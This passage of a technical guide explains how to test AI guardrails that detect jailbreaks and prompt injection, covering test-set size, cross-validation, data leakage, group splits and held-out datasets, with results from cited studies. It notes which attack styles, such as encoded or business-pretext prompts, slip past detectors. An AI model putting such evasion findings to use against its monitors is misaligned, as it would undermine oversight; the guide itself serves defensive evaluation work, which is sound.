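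Measuring the rate itself takes even more data than showing that it is below a limit. Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, calculated how much is needed for programs that read handwriting. For an error rate of about 1%, they recommend at least 10,000 independent characters, enough to expect 100 errors. With that many, there is 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1.25 times the measured one, and a 30% difference between two programs' error rates is significant. A guardrail with a false positive rate of 0.05% would need 200,000 harmless messages to produce 100 errors. The bank could take that many from its log and have people label only the ones the guardrail flags.

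### Fixing the number of test cases instead

A better approach for large datasets is to decide how precise the result has to be, put enough examples of each class in the test set, and train on the rest. For an expected recall $r$ and a margin of $d$ either way, the approximate number of harmful examples is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}.$$

If recall is about 90%, measuring it to within 5 points takes about 140 harmful examples, and measuring it to within 3 points takes about 385. Suppose the bank eventually has 2,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless messages. It could test on 400 harmful and 6,000 harmless ones, leaving 1,600 harmful and 14,000 harmless ones for training and validation. If it later collects another 100,000 messages of the same kind, they can all go into training.

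The test set then has a base rate of 6.25%, which doesn't match traffic, but the bank can calculate precision at its real base rate with the formula given earlier.

### Cross-validation for small datasets

With only 50 harmful messages, the bank can't set aside enough for a precise test. It can instead use five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into five equal parts, training a guardrail on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been used for testing once. Each harmful message is then used to test a guardrail that wasn't trained on it. If the five guardrails catch 45 of the 50, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%, much narrower than the 60% to 98% from a single split.

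That interval is only approximate, because the five results aren't independent. Any two of the guardrails share three quarters of their training data. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the result's variance for every kind of data.

Using five folds is also a convention. In *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2025) tested two kinds of model on five datasets and found that the best number of folds was mostly between 4 and 20. In one dataset, the models had to predict the ages of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish. A simple linear model learned quickly, so five folds could be the best choice, depending on how noisy the data were assumed to be. For a random forest, a more complex model, five folds always left too little data for training. They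 also show that the average over all folds is never more variable than the most variable single fold, even though the training sets overlap.

If the bank also uses the five test results to choose a threshold, the reported recall will be too high. Nested cross-validation prevents this with a second loop. For each of the five outer test parts, the bank runs a separate cross-validation on the other four parts to choose the model and threshold, then measures the chosen guardrail on the outer part. With five inner folds and 10 candidate settings, this takes 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 training runs, plus five to retrain with the chosen settings. That is easy for a small logistic model like Hassan and Hossain's, but usually takes too much computation for a guardrail based on a large language model.

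Cross-validation also measures a method of building guardrails rather than the guardrail the bank will use, because the bank trains that one afterwards on all the data. The method is easy to get wrong, and Dobbin and Simon report that many journals and reviewers distrust cross-validation because researchers have so often misused it. A single test set has the practical advantage that someone outside the team can keep it from the team until the guardrail is finished.

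### Testing only on real traffic

A random split is a poor choice when most of the data are synthetic. Suppose the bank has 20,000 harmless messages written by a language model and 2,000 from real customers. A random fifth would contain about 4,000 synthetic messages and 400 real ones. If the guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of the synthetic messages and 3% of the real ones, the measured false positive rate will be about 0.7%, less than a quarter of the 3% that customers will experience.

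The bank should use the synthetic messages for training and only real ones for testing. One version of GovTech's off-topic guardrail, for example, did far worse on outside datasets than on its synthetic test. Some of the real messages should also go into the validation set, because a threshold chosen on synthetic text may not work well on customers' messages. If the guardrail does badly on real messages, moving a few hundred of them into training may be worth the less precise test results.

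### Guardrails that need no training

Some guardrails are general-purpose language models with a prompt that contains the policy. The bank doesn't train them, so it doesn't need a training set, but it still has to write the prompt and perhaps choose a threshold. It can't fairly test the guardrail on any messages it used to do that.

Suppose the bank tries 20 prompts on the same 100 harmful messages and keeps the best. If every prompt has a true recall of 85% and their mistakes are unrelated, the one it keeps will catch about 91 messages on average, purely by luck. In practice the prompts would make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from luck would be smaller. Example messages that the bank pastes into the prompt also count as training data.

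Even a guardrail with no prompt and no training can need data to set its threshold. In their benchmark for IBM, Zizzo and colleagues included a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the filter's threshold at the highest improbability score of any prompt in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, so those prompts can't give an unbiased test of it.

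The textbook chapter *Spending our Data* describes labelled data as a budget, and a prompted guardrail lets the bank use most of it for testing. With 5,000 messages, the bank could write and adjust the prompt on 1,000 and test on 4,000, reversing the usual 80/20 split. The test set would contain 40 harmful messages, and catching 36 would give an interval of 77% to 96% for the catch rate. If the bank wants to compare this guardrail with one it trained, it should run both on the smaller test set, which must not have been used to develop either one.

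### An 80/20 test against unseen datasets

Zizzo and colleagues also trained four guardrails on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. They removed duplicates within and between the datasets, split each into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and set aside 20% of the training part for validation. They then tested the guardrails on nine datasets they had not used for training or validation. To reduce computation, they took at most 2,000 prompts from each dataset's test part.

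DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise attacks, performed best on the 80/20 test. The numbers of caught attacks and false alarms below are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| | Test part of the 80/20 split | Unseen datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 1,844 | 376 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,543 | 10,327 |
| Base rate | 16.2% | 3.5% |
| Attacks caught | About 1,776 | About 342 |
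| Recall | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| False alarms | About 40 | About 300 |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 53.3% |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.672 |

The fall in F1 from 0.970 to 0.672 looks like a collapse, but part of it comes from the make-up of the second test. Changing one quantity at a time separates the causes:

| What changes from the 80/20 test | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
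| Nothing | 97.8% | 0.970 |
| Recall only | 97.7% | 0.942 |
| Base rate only | 89.3% | 0.927 |
| False positive rate only | 86.5% | 0.911 |
| Base rate and false positive rate | 54.7% | 0.698 |
| All three | 53.3% | 0.672 |

The number of false alarms for each attack caught rose by a factor of about 39, mostly because the effects of the false positive rate and the base rate multiply. The higher false positive rate contributed a factor of 6.9, the lower base rate 5.3, and the lower recall less than 1.1.

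The base rate dropped to 3.5% because the unseen attack datasets were small (one had 18 prompts). Different datasets would have given a different figure, so the drop isn't a flaw in the guardrail. The rise in the false positive rate is a flaw, and it is far too large to be chance. DeBERTa had learned what harmless prompts look like in its training datasets, and it was about seven times as likely to flag harmless prompts from elsewhere. Its AUC fell only from 0.996 to 0.976, so a higher threshold might have removed many of the false alarms, though recall would have dropped somewhat.

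A similar fall in F1 can have a different cause. Zizzo and colleagues also trained a random forest that uses only the words in a prompt, and its F1 fell from 0.762 to 0.565 because its recall dropped from 61.8% to 39.6%. Its false positive rate stayed below 0.1% on both tests. An operator could try to fix DeBERTa's problem by raising the threshold, but the random forest needs to catch more attacks.

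The ranking of the guardrails also changed. On the 80/20 test, DeBERTa's F1 was well above the 0.916 of a classifier based on GPT-2, an older language model. On the unseen datasets, the GPT-2 classifier ranked first with an F1 of 0.720. It caught fewer attacks than DeBERTa (about 284 versus 342) but raised fewer false alarms (about 129 versus 300).

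## Leakage between training and test data

A random split often separates closely related examples, putting some in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose 30% of the attacks in the bank's test set have a near-copy in the training set. If the guardrail catches 99% of those and 70% of the rest, its measured recall is 78.7%, although it would catch only 70% of new attacks.

Reviewers have been finding mistakes like this for years. The oldest review in Kapoor and Narayanan's table, from 2012, found errors in 27 of 71 medical papers. One from 2020 found them in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers, and one from 2021 found them in all 62 of the radiology papers it covered. The table also counts related errors, such as unrepresentative test data. In research on the security of language models, *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found data leakage in 57% of the papers it reviewed. In an experiment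 with models that detect vulnerabilities in code, adding a fifth of the test set to the training data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

### How related examples end up on both sides

Exact copies are the simplest case, and Zizzo and colleagues removed them before making their 80/20 split. Copies with added text are harder to spot. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited the 5,000 texts they used to test their guardrail for AI agents. About two thirds were texts in one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to identify the label. Adding a wrapper to the same texts lowered the false positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised recall from 86.0% to 98.0%.

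That guardrail works partly by comparing each input with 565 reference texts, which serve as its training data. Some of these texts were also in the test set. An earlier version of the paper concluded that this overlap didn't inflate the results, but the audit corrected that conclusion.

Prompts built from the same template can also end up on both sides of the split. When Akhi tested a classifier on a random 10% of the synthetic prompt-injection data, it scored 100%, and 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% on another test set with new documents, new attack wording and three types of attack that were missing from training. Repeated wording probably explains little of that drop, because the classifier caught every attack of two types included in training but missed about 245 of 300 attacks in encoded text, one of the missing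 types.

The AgentDrift records of AI agents come with a split that avoids shared templates between training and test data. *DriftNet* (2026) uses this split, so its detector can't score well by recognising a task from training instead of detecting the attack.

Messages from one person or conversation can leak in the same way. The LLMail-Inject dataset, which Wu and Maslowski used to test their detector, has more than 460,000 attacks from participants in a single challenge. People in such challenges often send many small variations on an attack that almost worked, and a random split would put some in the training data and others in the test data. The same can happen when a bank customer sends four messages about one stolen card.

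Rewriting or translating examples before the split almost guarantees leakage. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, has five dialect versions of each original prompt. If the researchers had put a random 90% of all the texts into training, a given test text would have had a one in 100,000 chance ($0.1^5$) of having none of the other five texts from the same prompt in the training set. Instead, they split the original prompts and kept every version of a prompt on the same side.

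### One question, many answers

A guardrail that screens answers is often trained on several models' answers to the same question. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of data to compare encoders and decoders as safety judges. Encoders are fairly small models that read a whole text at once and output a score, while decoders are usually larger and generate their verdict as text. The researchers sent 9,968 prompts to 16 language models, directly and through several attack techniques, and collected 563,216 answers. Seven automatic judges voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers trained the encoders on the results.

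With a random split of these answers, encoders could have scored well by memorising questions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions with 16 answers each, 14 of the answers are harmful for half of the questions, and two are harmful for the other half. A classifier that ignored the answer and only remembered whether most of a question's answers were harmful would be right 87.5% of the time on a random split, because nearly every question in the test data would also be in the training data. It would do no better than chance on new questions.

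Jeon and colleagues therefore put all rows with the same question text on the same side of the train-test split, regardless of which model answered or which attack technique was used. They also kept the share of harmful answers similar across the five folds.

The encoders' thresholds were chosen on validation data before the encoders were tested on 42,899 answers to prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. The smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.547, compared with 0.385 for Llama Guard 4, a decoder, and could process up to 187 times as many conversations per second. Three prompted language models had a higher F1 than both encoders.

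The absolute scores are hard to interpret. According to the paper, the test labels describe the prompts rather than the answers. If so, at least 7% of the labels should be harmful, because JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests alone make up that share of the test prompts. But the published precision and recall imply that only about 4% of the answers counted as harmful.

The test prompts may also overlap with the training prompts, even though they come from different datasets. *JailbreakBench* (2024) took 18 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 27 from a collection that later became part of HarmBench. Jeon and colleagues trained on both AdvBench and HarmBench. The overlap affects at most 45 of their 1,400 test prompts, so it has probably changed the overall score little. However, 45 prompts would be nearly half of JailbreakBench's harmful requests.

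### One generator for both sides

If a language model writes all the examples, the training and test sets share its style. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that generated prompts tend to be too clean and too explicit, and that a classifier can learn these traits instead of the intended distinction. A random split wouldn't reveal this because the traits appear in both sets, as a clue like message length would.

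A tester can at least split the source material before generating any data. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), on a classifier for legal communications, describes splitting the themes, text templates, key phrases and invented organisations into four parts that share no paraphrases. The generator then produces each part of the dataset from its own share of the material. Memorising training phrases therefore doesn't help a model on the test data, but the generator's style is the same throughout, which is another reason to keep real users' messages for the final test.

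### Finding near-duplicates

*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, offers three ways to find repeated texts. Hashing reduces each text to a short code and finds exact copies. If the program first standardises details such as capital letters, hashing also finds copies that differ only in those details. MinHash finds texts that share a lot of wording, and embeddings find texts with similar meanings.

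MinHash works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of different n-grams in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

"How do I reset my online banking PIN today" and the same question ending in "tomorrow" each have seven three-word runs. They share six, and there are eight distinct runs in total, so $J$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

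Comparing full lists of n-grams for every pair of texts would be slow. MinHash instead gives each possible n-gram a pseudo-random number and keeps only the smallest number among each text's n-grams. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. If the program repeats this with 128 different numberings and the smallest numbers match in 96 of them, the estimated similarity is 96/128, or 0.75.

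To save more time, the program can divide the 128 results into 16 bands of eight and compare only texts that match on at least one whole band. Two texts with similarity $J$ do so with probability $1-(1-J^8)^{16}$, which is about 95% for a similarity of 0.8 and 6% for 0.5.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) measured n-gram overlap between a guardrail's training data and two benchmarks. Short n-grams overlapped because of common words, but the overlap fell to zero at ten words. This rules out long copied passages. However, a ten-word check can't detect copied messages shorter than ten words, and 45% of the bank's real messages have fewer than five.

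N-gram checks usually miss rewritten test items. *INFUSER* (2026) notes this limit for 13-word n-grams. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for equivalents of the problems in two programming benchmarks, then applied filters that AI developers use to remove test items from training data. The best filter removed 6.5% of the equivalents for one benchmark and 0.3% for the other.

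Safety datasets have the same problem. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) compared public attack datasets with one another. AdvBench shared few 13-word sequences with the other datasets, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase in them, according to an embedding model. About 10% of HarmBench prompts also had a close paraphrase in another dataset.

### Splitting by group

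A group split keeps related examples together:

1. Record where each example came from: the customer, the conversation, the original prompt if it is a rewrite, and the template or seed if a program generated it.
2. Link any two examples that share one of these identifiers.
3. Also link any two whose n-grams or embeddings are more similar than a chosen threshold.
4. Put two examples in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
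5. Assign whole groups to the training, validation or test set. Start with the largest, and put each one where it best fits the planned numbers of harmful and harmless examples.
6. Only then make rewrites, translations or other variations, and only from the training examples.
7. Find the closest training example for every test example, and read the 50 closest pairs.

Suppose messages 1 and 2 come from one conversation, message 2 is nearly identical to message 3 from another customer, and message 4 is a Polish translation of message 3. All four belong in one group, even though messages 1 and 4 may look unrelated.

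If the test is meant to measure performance on rewrites, as in the dialect study, the tester can rewrite test examples too. Those rewrites stay in the test set, and each original and its rewrites count as one group when the tester calculates a margin of error.

Very common messages, such as "card declined", need different treatment because thousands of customers will keep sending them after launch. If the group split sends every copy to training, the test covers only less common messages. The bank can report that result, which shows how the guardrail handles new wording, and separately check its decisions on the few hundred most common messages. Weighting the two false positive rates by each set's share of traffic gives the overall false positive rate.

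### Choosing the similarity threshold

The bank can choose a threshold by testing it on known rewrites. Suppose it has 22,000 messages, rewrites 1,000 of them by hand, and counts how many rewrites each threshold links to their originals:

| Similarity threshold | Rewrites linked | Largest group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 310 of 1,000 | 40 messages |
| 0.85 | 870 of 1,000 | 160 messages |
| 0.70 | 990 of 1,000 | 13,500 messages |

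At a similarity threshold of 0.95, most rewrites could still be split from their originals across the training and test sets, which would make the test score too high. At 0.70, chains of loosely similar messages join more than half the dataset into one group. That group is too big for the test set, so it has to go into training, which leaves the more unusual messages for testing. Of the three thresholds, 0.85 works best for this dataset.

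A low threshold does more harm if the tester deletes matches instead of grouping them, because grouping keeps all the prompts. *Fine-T2I* (2026) points out that n-gram matching can remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. "How do I block a stolen card?" and "How do I use a stolen card?" are nearly identical as text, but a guardrail should learn to treat them differently.

Similarity thresholds don't carry over between embedding models. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the pairs they checked with a similarity above 0.8 were true equivalents, but another model might give the same score to two texts that only share a topic. *StepGuard* (2026), about a guardrail for AI agents, reports that at least 99.7% of test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 to the nearest training instruction. This suggests that near-copies are rare, but it doesn't rule out looser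 rewrites. The paper also gives the average similarity between neighbouring examples within the training data, a useful baseline for judging such figures.

### Leakage through choices

Information also leaks when developers use test results to make decisions. In the earlier example, trying 20 prompts on 100 harmful messages and keeping the best raised measured recall by about six points through luck alone. The effect is the same if the attempts are spread over a year. If the bank tests 50 versions of its guardrail on the same 400 harmful messages, and all have a true recall of 90% and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 93.4%.

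Leakage can happen even in a careful study. Narendra's guardrail is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a larger model at one layer. Each test used a different pair of datasets that the classifier hadn't trained on. Narendra first chose the layer for each test using only the other datasets, which is sound. But the main results use a single layer for all the tests, chosen by averaging over all of them. Each dataset contributed to that average whenever it wasn't being tested, so it influenced which layer was used in its own test. The effect is probably small, because many layers do about equally well.

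*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) describes how to choose a guardrail's prompt without this kind of leakage. The researchers divide the data into one part for writing prompts, one for choosing between them, and one for the final test. In the simpler of their two methods, a language model writes 20 prompts using the first part. The researchers then use the second part to calculate an upper limit for each prompt's missed-attack rate, which is one minus recall. They reject any prompt whose limit is above the target, and choose the remaining prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless messages.

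Testing 20 prompts gives 20 chances for one to look good by luck. To have 90% confidence in the final choice, each prompt's limit has to hold with 99.5% confidence (1 − 0.10/20). In one dataset, whose second part had 149 attacks, a single prompt chosen in advance could miss up to nine and still be shown to have a missed-attack rate below 10%, but each of the 20 candidates could miss only five. This stricter requirement makes it harder for any prompt to pass, and the method found no acceptable prompt in 4 of 12 settings.

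The other method lets the language model keep rewriting prompts in response to the results, but limits what those results reveal. If the upper limit from the first part of the data is higher than the one from the second part, the program returns the limit from the first part, which reveals only that the prompt passed the check. Otherwise it returns a rounded figure and uses up some of a fixed budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

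This method found an acceptable prompt in all 12 settings. In a further check on 50 random splits of one dataset, with a target of 20%, it accepted a prompt 49 times, and all 49 met the target on the final test. But the guarantee covers only attacks from the same source as the data. Jawad and colleagues removed exact copies and then split at random, so attacks written from new templates could get through more often.

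A company can get much of the same protection with simple rules. *Narrow Decision Models* fixes its metrics and decision rules in advance and opens the final test data only once. During development, the researchers can query a separate hidden set, but only with a fixed list of questions and a budget for each experiment. Any model trained after they open the final data doesn't count towards the decision to accept the system.

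At the bank, someone outside the guardrail team could keep a sealed test set and run the team's candidate guardrails on it, perhaps four times a year. The team would see the recall and false positive rate, but not the individual mistakes. Before a major release, the bank would also label a fresh set of messages. If the new guardrail does worse on the fresh set than on the sealed one, the bank can run both sets through a version that predates the first sealed test. If that older version does worse by the same amount, the fresh messages are probably just harder. If only the new version does worse, the team has probably fitted it to the sealed set.

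### Public benchmarks in the training data

Nobody can keep a public benchmark out of all training data, and some developers train on benchmark prompts deliberately. *TAP* (2026) describes 2,851 prompts for teaching a language model to refuse unsafe requests. They include 509 requests from AdvBench, 90 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, and about 2,000 rewrites by a language model. A model trained on them could get a high score on JailbreakBench just by memorizing the requests. The paper tests on 144 other prompts, only two of which had a similarity above 0.90 to a training prompt.

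It can also happen by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in one of Olmo 3's training datasets, although Olmo's developers report results on that benchmark. (They have since fixed the error.)

Removing the matching items may not be enough to make the rest of the benchmark a fair test. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewrites of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on other texts that resembled the questions barely changed the score. Accuracy on a related benchmark didn't improve either, but that comparison is weak because Olmo scored close to chance there. If guardrails behave the same way, a developer who trains on half of HarmBench can't fairly test on the other half.

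### Why Qwen3Guard did so badly on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests the guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts but says the test can't prove it.

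Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that passed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. The published figures don't give recall for each part, but they narrow it to a small range:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
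| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points but its recall hardly changed, so almost all of the drop comes from the smaller share of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's recall, however, fell sharply. The sample of new prompts is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, but chance can't explain a drop of more than 50 points.

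Granite Guardian's drop was small, but the model performed poorly. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both parts and was wrong on 34% of the harmless ones. Young reports that it labeled only 12.5% of harmful prompts as safe, so many of its errors must have been outputs with no usable verdict. In 11.1% of cases it replied to the prompt instead of classifying it.

The new prompts were also harder. Public prompts often ask outright for something harmful, such as a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. Many of the new ones sound like ordinary work requests, such as one in which someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A guardrail that had never seen any benchmark could easily catch the cryptocurrency request and miss the database one, which some policies would allow anyway. The best guardrail caught only 25% of the attacks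 that used a business pretext. Young wrote the new prompts to test attacks that seemed likely to work, so low recall is unsurprising.

Harder prompts could therefore explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop, and memorisation may have added to it. To separate the two, a tester could write new prompts that are as blunt as the public ones, and run them alongside the public prompts and the new disguised ones. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of the new blunt prompts, memorisation would explain little of the drop. If it caught 60%, about 30 points of the drop would come from the guardrail having trained on the public prompts or on others like them.

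## Holding out whole sources, attack types and formats

A group split keeps near-copies on the same side, but the training and test sets still draw on the same sources. Suppose the bank has attacks from a hacking forum, its own staff and a data supplier. With a random or group split, some attacks from each source go into training and some into the test, so the test measures how well the guardrail handles more attacks from those three sources. If the bank instead trains on the forum and staff attacks and tests on the supplier's, the test measures how well the guardrail handles a source that was not in its training data. The guardrail usually does worse on this second test, and sometimes much worse.

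### Leave-one-dataset-out

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) repeats this test for every source:

1. Remove duplicates between sources as well as within them.
2. Set one source aside. Train the guardrail on all the others, and choose its threshold on them too.
3. Test it on the source that was set aside.
4. Repeat until each source has been the test set once, and report every result separately.

If $D_1,\dots,D_K$ are the sources and $f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i}$ is the guardrail trained on all of them except $D_i$, the result for source $i$ is

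$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\right).$$

Many public datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A tester can calculate recall for the first kind and a false positive rate for the second, but not AUC, which needs both classes. The tester can pool the scores from all $K$ tests to get a single AUC, but those scores come from $K$ different guardrails and may be on different scales. The pooled AUC can therefore fall even if each guardrail ranks its own test examples well.

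The second step is easy to break by accident. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) excludes its held-out sources from the design of the classifier's features, as well as from training, model selection and threshold tuning. If an engineer reads the supplier's attacks, notices a lot of encoded text and adds a feature to detect it, those attacks are no longer new to the guardrail.

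### Cross-validation against LODO on 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much difference this makes. The guardrails were probes, which read a language model's internal activity. Fomin trained them on 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to extract a password. The harmless text included everyday instructions and old emails from the energy company Enron. Two datasets used the same password task, so Fomin merged them for LODO.

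| Language model | AUC in five-fold cross-validation | AUC under LODO | Published gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The last two AUCs in the table actually differ by 16.9 points.) All four probes looked almost perfect in cross-validation, which didn't show that the Qwen ones would do so much worse on a new source. Results on the official test sets that come with some of the datasets were no better at predicting performance on a new source. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on those test sets.

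For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared the Llama probe's accuracy when it had trained on other samples from the dataset with its accuracy when it had trained on none:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Official test set | LODO | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
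| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The Enron row is the most worrying for an operator. All the emails are harmless, so the accuracies correspond to false positive rates of 0.8% for a probe trained on Enron emails and 17.4%, about 22 times as high, for one that was not. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps may be due to chance.

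### What the gap consists of

One likely cause is that a sample's source can reveal its label. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a probe can do well in cross-validation by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to name each sample's source, which is the classifier two-sample test with 18 sources instead of two. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing, when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. It was right 89.1% of the time when it used the raw activity.

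This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the source, because business emails and requests for weapons would be easy to tell apart even if they came from the same source. The gap also wasn't confined to datasets with one class, since it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts. Fomin then examined the 50 most influential features in a probe that used the autoencoder's features, and found 14 whose influence fell by at least half when some dataset was left out of training. Deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

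Seven standard remedies also made little difference:

| Remedy | Change in overall LODO result |
| --- | --- |
| Training the probe so that its features don't reveal the source | +0.4 points |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activity that best identify the source | −1.75 points |
| Giving samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 points |
| The same, with milder weights | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
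| Balancing harmful and harmless samples | 0.0 points |
| Deleting source-dependent features (on Gemma) | +0.7 points |

Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of tool-output attacks. Some of the information that identifies a source evidently also helps identify attacks, so a developer can't simply remove it. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, and a better version of one of them might work.

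Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 recovered part of the loss, raising the pooled F1 under LODO from 0.793 to 0.848. But the best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, and an operator doesn't know in advance which threshold is best for a new source.

Results on individual datasets varied widely. On the attack-only datasets, the Llama probe's recall under LODO ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 98.9% on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A tester should therefore look at the spread of LODO results, especially the worst ones, before the average.

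### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

LODO can leave close relatives of the test source in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of plain harmful requests, so a probe tested on one has usually trained on the other. Fomin also ran a stricter test that left out every dataset in a category at once:

| Category left out | Accuracy under LODO | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
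| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For harmful requests, more than a third of the LODO accuracy depended on having a similar dataset in training. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, the other datasets in the category hardly helped. Accuracy on one of these datasets, a collection of email attacks, rose by 9.9 points when the others in its category were removed from training. The category label is a poor guide to how similar two datasets are, which is a good reason to run both tests if training is fast. Each round took minutes with Fomin's logistic regressions, but retraining a large language model 17 times may take more compute than the answer justifies.

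Akhi held out three attack types within a single synthetic dataset, and accuracy fell from 100% on a random split to the 75.5% mentioned earlier. Flagging every prompt would have achieved 66.0%. In repeat runs, the classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on and about 45% of attacks of the withheld types, including 88.1% of those split into pieces but only 18.2% of encoded ones. Accuracy would have been higher if the test had contained fewer withheld attacks, so recall for each attack type is more useful.

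A few examples of a new type can be enough to fix this. When Akhi moved 24 of the 480 encoded and split attacks into training, accuracy on the remaining attacks and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Moving 120 did no better. The gain also held for attacks built from templates that weren't among the 24. By contrast, training on a quarter of the original data gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it. However, adding the encoded and split attacks also made the classifier flag nearly all harmless encoded prompts.

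Holding out attack types doesn't replace holding out sources. Akhi's classifier caught 22.2% of 60 injections from a public dataset of human-written prompts. A released detector that had caught all 300 of the encoded attacks caught 36.7% of these injections. The only detector that did well, at 98.3%, had trained on other prompts from the same dataset.

Some guardrails catch an attack type almost as well when it is left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a guardrail against attacks that try to extract an application's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out in turn, the guardrail caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false alarms. The four families share a goal, so this is good evidence that the guardrail can detect that goal in new wording. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence, because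 the researchers split one pool of harmless prompts between training and testing. To measure false alarms on prompts from unfamiliar customers, a tester has to hold out a harmless source too.

### Separating the request from the technique

Most attacks combine a request, such as how to empty someone's account, with a technique for getting it past the guardrail. A dataset may vary one but barely vary the other. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the released prompts for one jailbreak method made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so a guardrail could have caught them all by recognising the request. The study therefore combined the method with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the added string to see whether the guardrail was reacting to the request or the string.

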